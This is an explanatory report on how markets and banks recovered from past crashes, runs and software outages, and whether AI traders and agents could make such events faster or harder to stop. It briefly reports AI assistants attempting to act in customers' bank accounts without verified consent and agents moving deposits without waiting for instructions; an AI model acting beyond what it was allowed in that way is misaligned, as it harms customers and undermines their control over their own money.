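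In their first paper on the episode, Khandani and Lo quote Goldman's finance chief, who spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If the funds' risk models had been right, not even one such day would be expected in the lifetime of the universe. The models were calibrated on a history in which few other funds held the same positions. AI systems that learn from past prices could likewise fail to account for other AI systems holding the same positions.

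### 6 May 2010: a pause and 20,000 cancelled trades

The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the Flash Crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's timeline and also analyze every account that traded the main futures contract.

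Share indices were already down by more than 4% that afternoon, according to the official summary reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

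This rule could make the program sell faster even when no new buyers had arrived. If 30,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 2,700 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000, it sells 5,400. Something similar happened just before 2:45:28, when high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), another blog post, reprints the regulators' lesson that high volume in a volatile market is not a reliable sign that there are enough buyers.

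The traders who stood between buyers and sellers had little capacity to absorb the fund's sale. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. They also found that the fastest of these traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. In a 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

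By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 remained, under 1% of the morning's level. At that moment the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading because the next trades would have moved the E-mini's price by more than six index points. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out none of them. It then reopened with an auction, as on a normal morning, and prices stabilised.

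The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs this market, credits the pause with the recovery, according to *The CME response states in part* (2010). The exchange has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. Prices recovered without anyone having to find the program and switch it off, because there were now enough buyers for the other 40,000 contracts.

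Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too fast, and other traders had left only placeholder orders to buy at a cent, which they never expected to be filled. Small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell a share once its price falls below a set level, therefore reached the market when there were few real buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by nearly 1,000 points but recovered to close 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

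Exchanges then cancelled those 20,000 trades. They do this by choosing a reference price and voiding every trade that differs from it by at least a set percentage, which was 60% in this case. If a share cost $40 at 2:40, a sale at $16 or less was cancelled, but a sale at $17 stood and the seller lost $23 a share. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* describes a Nasdaq proposal for large market events with a 30% threshold, which would have cancelled the $17 sale too.

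Cancelling trades can also cause losses for the traders whose buying helps end a crash. Suppose a trader buys that share at $15 and resells it at $38 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, she has sold a share she doesn't own and must buy another at $40. She loses $2 instead of gaining $23. Traders who expect this may stay out of the market during a crash, when their buying would help most.

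Trading halts also have side effects. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators at first suspected the New York Stock Exchange of making matters worse by slowing trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes* reports that the SEC soon proposed circuit breakers that would apply on all exchanges when a share moved by 10% in five minutes. Exchanges were still working on common rules in December 2025, when the SEC published a proposal on how to halt and resume trading after operational faults.

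China had a worse experience with trading halts in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that closed its share markets for the day after a 7% fall. This happened on two of the rule's first four days, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities then suspended the rule. A five-second pause gives buyers time to act, and it gives sellers less reason to panic than a halt that could last until the next day.

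### Knight Capital: a rollback that made things worse

On 1 August 2012 only one firm failed, Knight Capital, but it handled about 10% of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened.

Knight had installed new order software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. That server still contained an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that had once switched it on. When the market opened, customers' orders with this setting reached the eighth server and started the old function. The function no longer tracked how many shares it had already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes.

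While the faulty orders were going out, Knight's engineers rolled back the new software on the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because the old function was on those servers too and the next orders activated it. A rollback is safe only if the older version can handle what the rest of the system now sends it. If ten banks return to last month's AI model after changing their own software to suit the new one, they could have the same trouble.

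By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions, about $10 million for every minute of the fault. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks, leaving Knight with the losses on the rest. That was harsh on Knight but fair to the firms on the other side, which had traded in good faith and would otherwise have lost their gains.

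The loss almost bankrupted Knight, according to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* (2013). Within a week, a group of investors put in $400 million and took about 70% of the business. In July 2013 Knight merged with a rival, GETCO. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. For everyone else, the disruption lasted less than an hour. Some traders received worse prices than they should have, but other brokers were able to handle orders that Knight could not.

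### Silicon Valley Bank: a run that stopped over a weekend

A run can damage a bank in the same way that forced selling damages a fund. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, together more than four fifths of the bank's deposits. In 2008 Washington Mutual, a larger bank, lost $16.7 billion in deposits over about ten days.

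Many of the customers were start-ups with the same investors, who told them to move their money on the same day. More than 90% of the deposits were above the American deposit insurance limit of $250,000, so customers had good reason to withdraw before others did. Each customer still had to make a decision and give an instruction, which took time. AI agents moving deposits could shorten that delay.

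Central banks can stop a run by lending a bank the cash to pay its customers. The bank hands over bonds as security and gets them back when it repays the loan, so it doesn't have to sell them at a bad price. But Silicon Valley Bank had placed too little security with the Federal Reserve before its run and couldn't transfer enough on Thursday night. Regulators closed it on Friday morning.

On Sunday the US government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, a New York bank that regulators closed the same day. The guarantee removed depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money, because they were sure to be repaid even if they waited. The Federal Reserve also offered all banks a new kind of loan. It would normally lend less than $85 against a bond with a face value of $100 that would sell for only $85. Now it lent the full $100, for up to a year, so other banks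 with the same kind of bonds could pay their depositors without selling the bonds at a loss.

Depositors could use their money again on Monday 13 March. Two weeks later First Citizens Bank took over the deposits and loans. Shareholders lost almost everything, and the deposit insurance fund expected to lose about $20 billion. Other large banks later had to replace much of that money. Withdrawals continued at other banks, and First Republic, another Californian bank, failed on 1 May despite the new loans.

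All of this depended on working computers. Over the weekend officials had a reliable record of each customer's deposits, so a guarantee could turn into usable money by Monday morning. If an AI failure had damaged the bank's records, the government could still have promised to repay everyone, but nobody could have told customers their balances. Similarly, a central bank can create any amount of money for emergency loans, but it needs working systems to take collateral and send the cash. Even with working systems, the transfers on Thursday night came too late.

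### August 2024: a large fall that nobody had to rescue

On Monday 5 August 2024 the Nikkei 225, Japan's main share index, fell by 12.4%, its worst day since 1987. Many investors had borrowed yen at very low interest rates to buy shares and other assets abroad. The Bank of Japan raised its rate on 31 July, and weak American job figures followed two days later.

The loop involved the currency as well as the share price. An investor who borrowed ¥160 million in July, when a dollar cost 160 yen, could exchange it for $1 million. By 5 August a dollar cost about 142 yen, and repaying the loan cost $1.13 million. Investors who sold assets and bought yen to repay their loans pushed the yen up further, which made repayment more expensive in dollars for everyone else who had borrowed yen.

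Misleading data may have added to the selling. The VIX, an index of how much movement traders expect in American shares, rose above 65 before the New York market opened. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that much of the jump came from dealers quoting buying and selling prices that were very far apart for options that hardly anyone was trading. Some funds automatically sell shares when the VIX rises, so these quotes could have led them to sell.

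Osaka's exchange briefly halted futures trading during Monday's fall, but shares still closed near their lowest point of the day. On Tuesday the Nikkei rose by 10.2%. On Wednesday a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan said that it would not raise rates while markets were unstable, which calmed them further. There was no emergency lending, and no large firm is known to have failed. Investors who had sold on Monday, by choice or because their lenders required it, were left with losses.

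How long the recovery took depends on which earlier level it is measured against. The Nikkei took eight days, until 13 August 2024, to pass its level from the Friday before the crash, but it did not return to its July peak until August 2025.

### Why markets recovered and some firms did not

| Episode | Time until prices or service returned | Who kept the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative funds, 2007 | about a week | investors in the funds, some of which closed |
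| Flash Crash, 2010 | 36 minutes after the program began to sell | people whose bad trades stood |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | about 45 minutes | Knight's shareholders |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | three days for its depositors | shareholders, some bondholders and other banks |
| Japanese shares, 2024 | eight days to the previous Friday's level | investors who sold at the bottom |

Prices can recover in seconds because that only requires buyers willing to pay more, but completed sales are much harder to reverse. If a fund sold shares too cheaply, returning them would move the loss to the buyer. Firms that had borrowed heavily often had to sell before prices recovered, so the recovery did not help them.

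Four of the episodes fit the recovery grade "restored with losses absorbed". Silicon Valley Bank is closer to "restored with lasting losses" because the bank failed, even though its customers had their money back after a weekend.

In each case, someone not caught up in the crash or run still had money and could use it. The money came mostly from private buyers in 2007 and 2024, and from the state in 2023. A shared AI model could leave fewer private buyers. If the funds that normally buy after a crash use the same model as the funds that are selling, they might also judge the shares to be worth less. A trading pause would also help less, because the reopening auction would collect orders from the same faulty systems. The pause would have to be long enough for people to overrule those systems, and five seconds is unlikely to be enough.

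These episodes also make recovery look easier than it is, because we only call a crash fast once prices have come back. After the crash of 1929, the Dow took 25 years to return to its peak. The S&P 500 peaked two months after the quantitative funds' week of heavy losses in 2007, fell by more than half, and did not pass that peak until 2013. Those falls lasted because customers stopped buying and borrowers stopped repaying, which made companies less valuable. If an AI failure kept factories and payment systems closed for weeks, many companies would be worth less for the same reason, and their lower share prices would reflect that real loss of value.

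## Would AI traders and AI agents make a crash or a bank run harder to stop?

A crash or a run stops when enough people decide not to sell or withdraw, or when someone supplies enough money to pay everyone who does. AI software might sell or withdraw when a person would not have, and it might do so too fast for a central bank's money to arrive in time. Economists have begun to test the first possibility in simulations, and the results vary widely between kinds of AI. The evidence on the second is little more than arithmetic, though the results are worrying.

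### Thirty investors and one fund

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, puts AI investors into a standard economic model of a run on a mutual fund.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty of them never sell. The other 30 decide, all at the same time, whether to redeem their share for 1 or stay until the fund's investments pay out. The payout depends on the fundamentals, written θ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the investments are doing. If nobody redeems, staying pays 2θ. Redemptions reduce this, because the fund has to give up assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, and the investors who stay bear the difference. If W investors redeem, staying pays

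2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W).

When θ = 0.6, redeeming pays 1. Staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems, but only 0.79 if the other 29 active investors all do, so each investor does best by doing what the others do. Below θ = 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do, and above roughly 0.77, staying is better even if everyone else redeems. A run between those two values is a panic caused by investors expecting one.

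Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning related to methods common in algorithmic trading. A Q-learning investor starts with no information about the game. It tries both actions, "redeem" and "stay", and keeps a score for each, which it adjusts according to what it earns, here over half a million rounds. The second kind was a large language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which received a written description of the game and chose between the same two actions. Each of the 30 investors was a separate request to the model, so they could not communicate.

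In the basic version, both kinds of investor got the easy cases right, all redeeming when θ was low and all staying when it was high. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors switched together at a single value of θ, while some language models redeemed and others stayed. Anand and colleagues found from the models' written reasoning that identical models with identical instructions had produced different predictions of what the others would do.

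They then added default risk, so that staying paid the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should not have changed its behaviour. The language models behaved as they had before, but the Q-learning investors all redeemed even when fundamentals were strong. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) call this outcome "lose-lose" in their summary, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, because every investor would have earned more by staying.

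### The hot stove effect

The Q-learning investors' mistake comes from how they update their scores. After each round in which an investor stays, its new score for staying is 90% of the old score plus 10% of what it just earned. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else redeems. Staying then pays 2 in 80% of rounds and nothing in the rest, so the score should be around the average payoff of 1.6. Five defaults in a row would reduce it from 1.6 to 0.94. Redeeming always pays 1, which is now higher, so the investor redeems. After that, it stays only when it picks an action at random, and its score for staying can't change until it does.

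Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. At θ = 0.8, the probability of five defaults in a row is only about one in 3,000, but half a million rounds give them many chances to occur. Each investor that leaves also makes the others more likely to follow. Once the other 29 have redeemed, staying pays only 1.05 on average, and a single default lowers the score to 0.94.

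This kind of run could be hard to stop with a promise. Suppose a government guaranteed 1.2 to everyone who stayed. A language model that read the announcement would have a good reason to stay whatever it expected the others to do, but a Q-learning investor doesn't read announcements and would learn about the guarantee only by staying and collecting the money. If its score for staying were 0.9, it would have to collect the 1.2 four times before the score passed 1. By the end of training in the experiment, investors chose at random in only about 0.7% of rounds, and half of those choices were to stay, so four tries would take about 1,200 rounds. In practice, a firm could override its software by hand if someone there noticed the problem in time.

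The language models behaved much more alike when Anand and colleagues gave each one its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the exact value. An investor with a low estimate can infer that others probably have low estimates too, and in theory everyone then redeems below a common threshold, which is about 0.57 with the experiment's numbers. This makes runs easier to predict but doesn't prevent them, because investors still redeem between 0.5 and 0.57, where all of them would do better by staying. Even with private estimates, some Q-learning investors kept redeeming when they should have stayed. Anand and colleagues suggest that regulators may also need circuit breakers.

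The experiment used only one language model, from 2025, which made a single decision and never observed anyone leaving. A firm that built a Q-learning trader would probably test it on strong fundamentals before trusting it with money, and would notice that it always sold. The result is still a useful warning about systems whose makers judge them by average returns, because a system can look cautious in testing when it has merely stopped trying one of its options.

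### When the depositors can watch the bank weaken

Real depositors can react to what others have already done. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested this with seven newer language models. In each simulation, the same model played all 15 of a bank's depositors for up to 12 rounds. Each round, the depositors saw the bank's finances from the previous round and stated how likely they were to withdraw. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash, then by selling assets at a discount. It would have survived if the depositors had stayed.

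The bank failed in 27 of the simulation's 35 runs, or 77%. Four of the models (two versions of GPT, Claude Sonnet and GLM) caused it to fail all five times, and DeepSeek was the only one that never did. DeepSeek was also the only language model in the ECB experiment, so the language models' calm behaviour there may be partly due to the choice of model, although that experiment used an older version and a different game. But DeepSeek wasn't always calm. When Fu and colleagues had the same models act as lenders deciding whether to renew loans to a company, the company defaulted in all five DeepSeek runs.

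Fu and colleagues deliberately set up the bank close to the point where it could either survive or fail, and they tried each model only five times, so the 77% is not an estimate of how often real banks would fail. When they retested four models with a stronger bank, the models still saved it in only three of 20 runs.

The simulation's use of random draws may also have raised the number of failures. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether it withdrew. A depositor that reports a 10% chance probably prefers to stay, but if it reports 10% in each of 12 rounds, the chance that it is made to withdraw in at least one of them is 72%. Fifteen mildly nervous depositors could therefore start a run even if none of them would have chosen to withdraw.

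Fu and colleagues also tested ways to stop the runs. The most effective was letting depositors form a coalition whose members locked their money in the bank, which reduced the failure rate to 26%. Paying depositors to stay helped less, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. Timing mattered most. When depositors or lenders had committed more than 45% of the money within the first three rounds, 82% of simulations ended well, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. The simulation enforced these commitments automatically, but real depositors would need a contract and a way to find each other, and they might have only a few hours.

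Another simulation, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), put language models into an asset market. The models showed many of the biases that economists have found in human investors, but they almost always acted on their forecasts. Human retail investors often don't, and someone who expects shares to fall may keep them anyway because selling takes effort. In a crash, this inertia reduces the number of shares that buyers have to absorb, so replacing these investors with software that sells promptly could make the fall deeper even if the software's forecasts were no worse than theirs. Changing the AI traders' instructions changed their behaviour, which could offer a way to limit such a fall. The paper leaves open whether any of this holds in markets where people and AI trade together.

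### A model of algorithmic herding

We can't tell from these experiments how much larger a real crash would become. Meng and Chen (2026) try to estimate this in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a separate work from the ESRB paper of the same title by Cecchetti and colleagues. In Meng and Chen's model, many traders receive AI forecasts that share some errors. Their trades affect prices, the prices affect the businesses whose value the AI is predicting, and developers later retrain the AI on the results.

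Meng and Chen summarize this loop in one quantity, r = φρβ/λ′. Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how similar their AI signals are, β is how strongly prices feed back into what the AI predicts, and λ′ describes how much trades move prices. As in Nagaraj and Lee's model of linked agents, the feedback multiplies an initial loss by 1/(1 − r). Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, so their main estimate is that AI could make losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger.

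That range depends entirely on calibration. Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, which multiply to 0.12. With λ′ equal to 1, extreme losses would be only 13% larger. Reaching 0.35 with those estimates requires a λ′ of about 0.34, so the upper end of the range depends heavily on a term outside the three headline estimates. The estimates are also indirect. The value of φ comes from the growing similarity of institutions' shareholdings, which could have other causes, such as the popularity of funds that track the same index. Meng and Chen acknowledge that measuring β properly would require an outside event that disrupted AI predictions.

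Some conclusions hold for any positive values of these numbers. If the AI systems share no errors, or if prices do not feed back into what they predict, r is zero and there is no amplification. If there are both shared errors and price feedback, the risk grows faster than the number of users. But these results depend on the model's assumptions, and the paper is inconsistent about λ, which it treats sometimes as market depth and sometimes as its inverse. A large sale hardly moves the price in a deep market, so it matters a good deal whether AI makes markets deeper or shallower.

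Meng and Chen also argue that a market could fail to regain its earlier variety of opinion even if AI use returned to its former level. Their model produces this result only because it assumes that analysts lose skill as they rely on AI.

The paper compares the model with the quarterly shareholdings of 10,957 American institutions from 2013 to 2024. If AI users make mistakes together because their signals are alike, their returns should be about as similar in a crisis as in calm periods. Among institutions the paper classifies as AI users, the spread of returns was 1.08 times as wide under stress as in calm periods, a difference that is not statistically significant. Among the others, it was 1.41 times as wide. That fits the model, but the period contains few crises, and quarterly data would hardly show a crash that begins and ends in one afternoon. The model gives a reason to expect deeper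 falls, but little basis for judging whether prices would recover as quickly as they did in the Flash Crash.

### Runs that unfold in minutes

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed both trading and deposits in a speech on AI in Milan on 16 November 2026 (Barr, 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*). He warned that traders who use similar models might all react to the same news at once and cause large price swings. TNOnline's *Fed*, a Brazilian report on the speech, says he was also concerned about hedge funds with large debts, which could have to sell quickly in a downturn.

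Barr's newer warning was about deposits. An AI agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at the bank and move the money without waiting for the customer's instruction. If many customers used similar agents, he said, a run could unfold in minutes, faster than banks can manage their cash or regulators can step in. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), he also said that large banks already see AI assistants trying to act in customers' accounts when the bank can't verify that the customer agreed. He didn't say how many attempts there had been or name the banks, and he was speaking for himself, not for the Federal Reserve.

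Three days earlier the Federal Reserve had published a survey in which 87% of its contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. CNA reports that the respondents pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and the chance that disappointing AI profits would bring down share prices. Barr added other concerns himself, including herding and fast-moving deposits, so the survey is not evidence of broad support for his warning about runs.

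Fast withdrawals can empty a bank before a loan from the central bank arrives. Suppose a bank has $40 million in cash and can borrow another $80 million from the central bank, but the loan takes four hours to arrange. If customers withdraw $8 million an hour, the bank still has $8 million when the loan arrives and can keep paying for 15 hours in total. If they withdraw $20 million an hour, the cash runs out after two hours, two hours before the loan arrives.

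| Withdrawals per hour | Bank can pay for, if the loan takes four hours | Bank can pay for, if the loan is ready at once |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| $10 million | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| $12 million | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| $20 million | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| $240 million | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

The loan helps only if withdrawals stay below the bank's cash divided by the delay, here $10 million an hour. If the run is 20% faster than that, the cash runs out before the loan arrives, and the bank survives less than three and a half hours instead of 12. A larger loan would make no difference. The bank needs more cash, slower withdrawals or a shorter delay. In practice, shortening the delay means placing collateral with the central bank and testing the arrangements before there is any trouble. Silicon Valley Bank had not done enough of this.

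Even a loan that is available immediately only delays the point at which the bank runs out of cash. In the fastest run in the table, the delay is 20 minutes, which is barely long enough for officials to meet and too short for them to agree on a guarantee. A weekend might not give them more time. The Federal Reserve's instant payment service operates around the clock, but its main system for large payments closes at weekends. Customers' agents could therefore move deposits on a Saturday while some of the usual channels for supporting the bank were shut.

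### Would the money really move that fast?

AI agents probably won't soon make bank runs harder to stop, at least among household depositors. Crosman (2026) points to technical hurdles and depositor inertia in the American Banker article *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*.

Transfer limits are one such hurdle. Suppose the bank in the example has 10,000 household customers with $20,000 each, and lets each customer transfer at most $5,000 a day online. If every customer's agent moved the maximum on the same morning, $50 million would leave, more than the bank's $40 million in cash. But the bank would survive the first four hours unless more than 80% of customers moved the maximum. With the loan in place, it could keep paying until the third day even if every customer moved the maximum each day. Large business accounts usually have much higher limits and more money above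 the insurance ceiling, so software that manages company cash seems more likely than household assistants to cause a very fast run.

Another obstacle is that an agent needs the customer's permission, and the bank has to accept it. Barr wants banks to check consent for each specific action and put technical limits on what agents can do. These controls would slow a run, but they could also cause one if the bank handled them badly. If a bank that customers already doubted suddenly blocked thousands of legitimate agents for security reasons, some customers would conclude that it had run out of money.

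Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published an essay in September 2026 asking whether an "agentic bank run" was coming. He fears that AI agents will move the money that most households now leave in low-interest accounts. BTC-ECHO's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten* gives the interest rates behind his argument: American current accounts pay an average of 0.1% and savings accounts 0.4%, while some newer competitors pay 3% to 5%. A household with $10,000 in a current account could earn roughly $300 to $500 a year instead of $10 by switching.

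Losing deposits to higher rates over several months would be a drain rather than a panic. The bank could raise its own rates, and its profits would suffer before its ability to repay depositors did. But it might end up with customers whose software was already set up to move their money, which would make a later scare more dangerous. The number of agents is small so far. BTC-ECHO reports about 69,000 active on x402, a payment standard for AI agents, though that count doesn't measure how much in bank deposits agents could move.

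AI advice may contribute to bank runs sooner than AI agents do. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a paper on simulated AI traders, cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of British adults said they had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. If a few popular chatbots all told worried customers that their bank looked unsafe, those customers could start a run by moving their money themselves. Controls on AI agents wouldn't prevent this, though the run would be slower than one carried out by software.

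In April 2026 a Bank of England committee judged that the financial system had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, which quotes this judgement, describes how a hydrologist with no trading experience used an AI coding tool to build an automated trading system. He worries that regulators are watching the banks while thousands of amateurs build similar systems on the same few models. Amateurs are unlikely to have enough money to move the main share markets, but they would be hard to reach in a crisis. Officials can telephone ten banks and ask them to switch off a faulty program, but they have no list of the people running one at home.

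### Triggers and weaknesses

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has a more basic objection to many of these warnings. He argues that listing possible triggers of a crisis is not an analysis of systemic risk, because almost anything can be a trigger and most triggers have no effect. In his view, a trigger leads to a crisis only when the system already has a weakness, such as heavy borrowing or a bank's reliance on deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment. In 2016 he and two colleagues made this argument about cyberattacks, which they thought would cause a systemic crisis only if they coincided with other events that were already undermining confidence.

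The objection applies to much writing about AI, perhaps including some of Danielsson's own. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) open with malicious use, misinformation and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its users did not intend) as ways AI can undermine financial stability. A false rumour spread by an AI agent is a trigger in Danielsson's sense. It would do little harm to a bank with insured depositors and plenty of cash, but even a rumour spread by a person could ruin a bank with neither.

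Speed is different because it can make a previously safe arrangement unsafe. The same bank, with the same balance sheet, can survive a four-hour wait for a loan if customers withdraw $8 million an hour, but not if they withdraw $20 million. According to Anand and colleagues, later work by Danielsson and Uthemann shows in a mathematical model that fast AI systems with common data could make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. Danielsson and Uthemann have also called for emergency facilities that open automatically, so that a bank wouldn't have to wait for officials to decide.

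## How long does repair take when a shared supplier fails?

A central bank can lend money to a bank that is losing deposits, but it can't repair software that the bank rents from another company. When that software fails, the bank and the supplier's other customers have to wait for the supplier to fix it. CrowdStrike and the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) have each published a detailed account of such a failure, and neither company blames an AI model. In both cases engineers corrected the original fault within three hours, but many customers waited much longer for their service to return.

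### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw a file, ten days to repair the machines

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends it small files of new detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files, Channel File 291, crashed Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024.

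The rules in this file could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Because every rule accepted any value in the 21st field, Falcon never had to read it, and the mismatch caused no problems for months. Then CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value there. Falcon read past the end of its list into invalid memory and crashed.

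CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because the test rules accepted anything in the 21st field. The software that checked new files wrongly assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 values. Four earlier sets of rules had worked, and CrowdStrike sent out the July set without first trying it on a small group of customers. Some customers ran an older version of Falcon in case the newest had faults, but this didn't protect them because the new rules went to every version since February.

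Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. A fault there stops the whole computer, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were safe. Those that had crashed often stayed down, because Falcon loads early during start-up to catch malicious software that also starts early. Each time a crashed computer restarted, Falcon read the faulty file again, and the computer could crash before it had downloaded the corrected version. CrowdStrike advised customers to plug in a network cable before restarting, since a wired computer gets online sooner than one on Wi-Fi.

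If this didn't work, somebody had to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only basic software, and delete the file by hand. Computers with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key. Virtual machines in a cloud data centre were easier to repair, because an engineer could remotely detach the virtual disk, delete the file using another machine and reattach the disk.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. If half of them had each needed fifteen minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would have taken about a million hours of work.

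According to CRN's *Microsoft*, United Airlines announced late on Friday 19 July that most of its systems had recovered, but GeekWire found airlines still recovering on Saturday morning. On Monday CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods. By the evening of 24 July more than 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were online, and by 29 July about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages make the recovery look a little faster than it was, because they include computers that never crashed. If a quarter of all installations had crashed, 97% online could still mean that 12% of the crashed ones were down.

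The effects also differed between sectors. The London Stock Exchange kept trading while its news service had problems. Many family doctors in England lost access to patient records and had a backlog the following week. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because the software that matches crews to flights, once restored, could not keep up with the changes. Delta put the cost at about $500 million.

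CrowdStrike says the rules in Channel File 291 were separate from Falcon's AI models, so the case is evidence about distributing software, not AI errors. Most large AI models run in data centres, where the supplier can replace a bad version for all customers at once. But a faulty model installed on bank terminals or electricity substation equipment could be as slow to repair as Falcon, particularly if it stopped those devices from connecting to the network.

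### AWS: a wrong address and twelve hours of queues

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with DynamoDB, a database service that many companies and other AWS services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the domain name system (DNS), which translates the name of an internet service into the numerical addresses of its computers. AWS constantly adds and removes computers, so it updates these addresses automatically. One program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three copies of a second program, each in a separate group of data centres, apply them.

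That night one of the copies was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy installed a much newer plan. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster copy, which had begun deleting outdated plans, deleted the old plan that had just come into use. This left DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia pointing to no servers, and its records in a state that none of the copies could repair. The fault could only happen with more than one copy, and AWS had installed several to make the system more reliable.

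DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes, but they had to repair some of their internal tools before they restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Customers could connect again by 2:40, but the main disruption lasted until 2:20 that afternoon.

Much of the delay came from EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 keeps a short-lived registration, called a lease, for each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it. During the outage, many leases expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew all the leases at once and got stuck.

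For example, suppose a program can process 100 renewal requests a minute, each request expires after ten minutes, and 5,000 arrive together. The program completes 1,000 in the first ten minutes. By then the other 4,000 have expired, and their machines send new requests that join the back of the queue. The program spends the next 40 minutes on the expired requests, and by the time it reaches the new ones they have expired too, so it runs at full speed but completes nothing more. If engineers clear the queue and let in 1,000 requests at a time, the program completes all 5,000 in 50 minutes.

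AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting the programs that handled the leases, and by 5:28 EC2 had renewed them all. New servers could then start but not communicate, because there was a backlog in sending out their network settings. Servers still waiting for their settings failed automatic health checks and were taken out of service, then put back when they passed the next check. The extra checks overloaded the health-check system, which began removing working capacity too. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36. EC2 was fully back at 1:50 p.m., but some customers of Redshift, another AWS database service, did not have service restored until 4:05 the next morning.

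The outage disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*. Customers who had copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could use them, though the copies were not always up to date.

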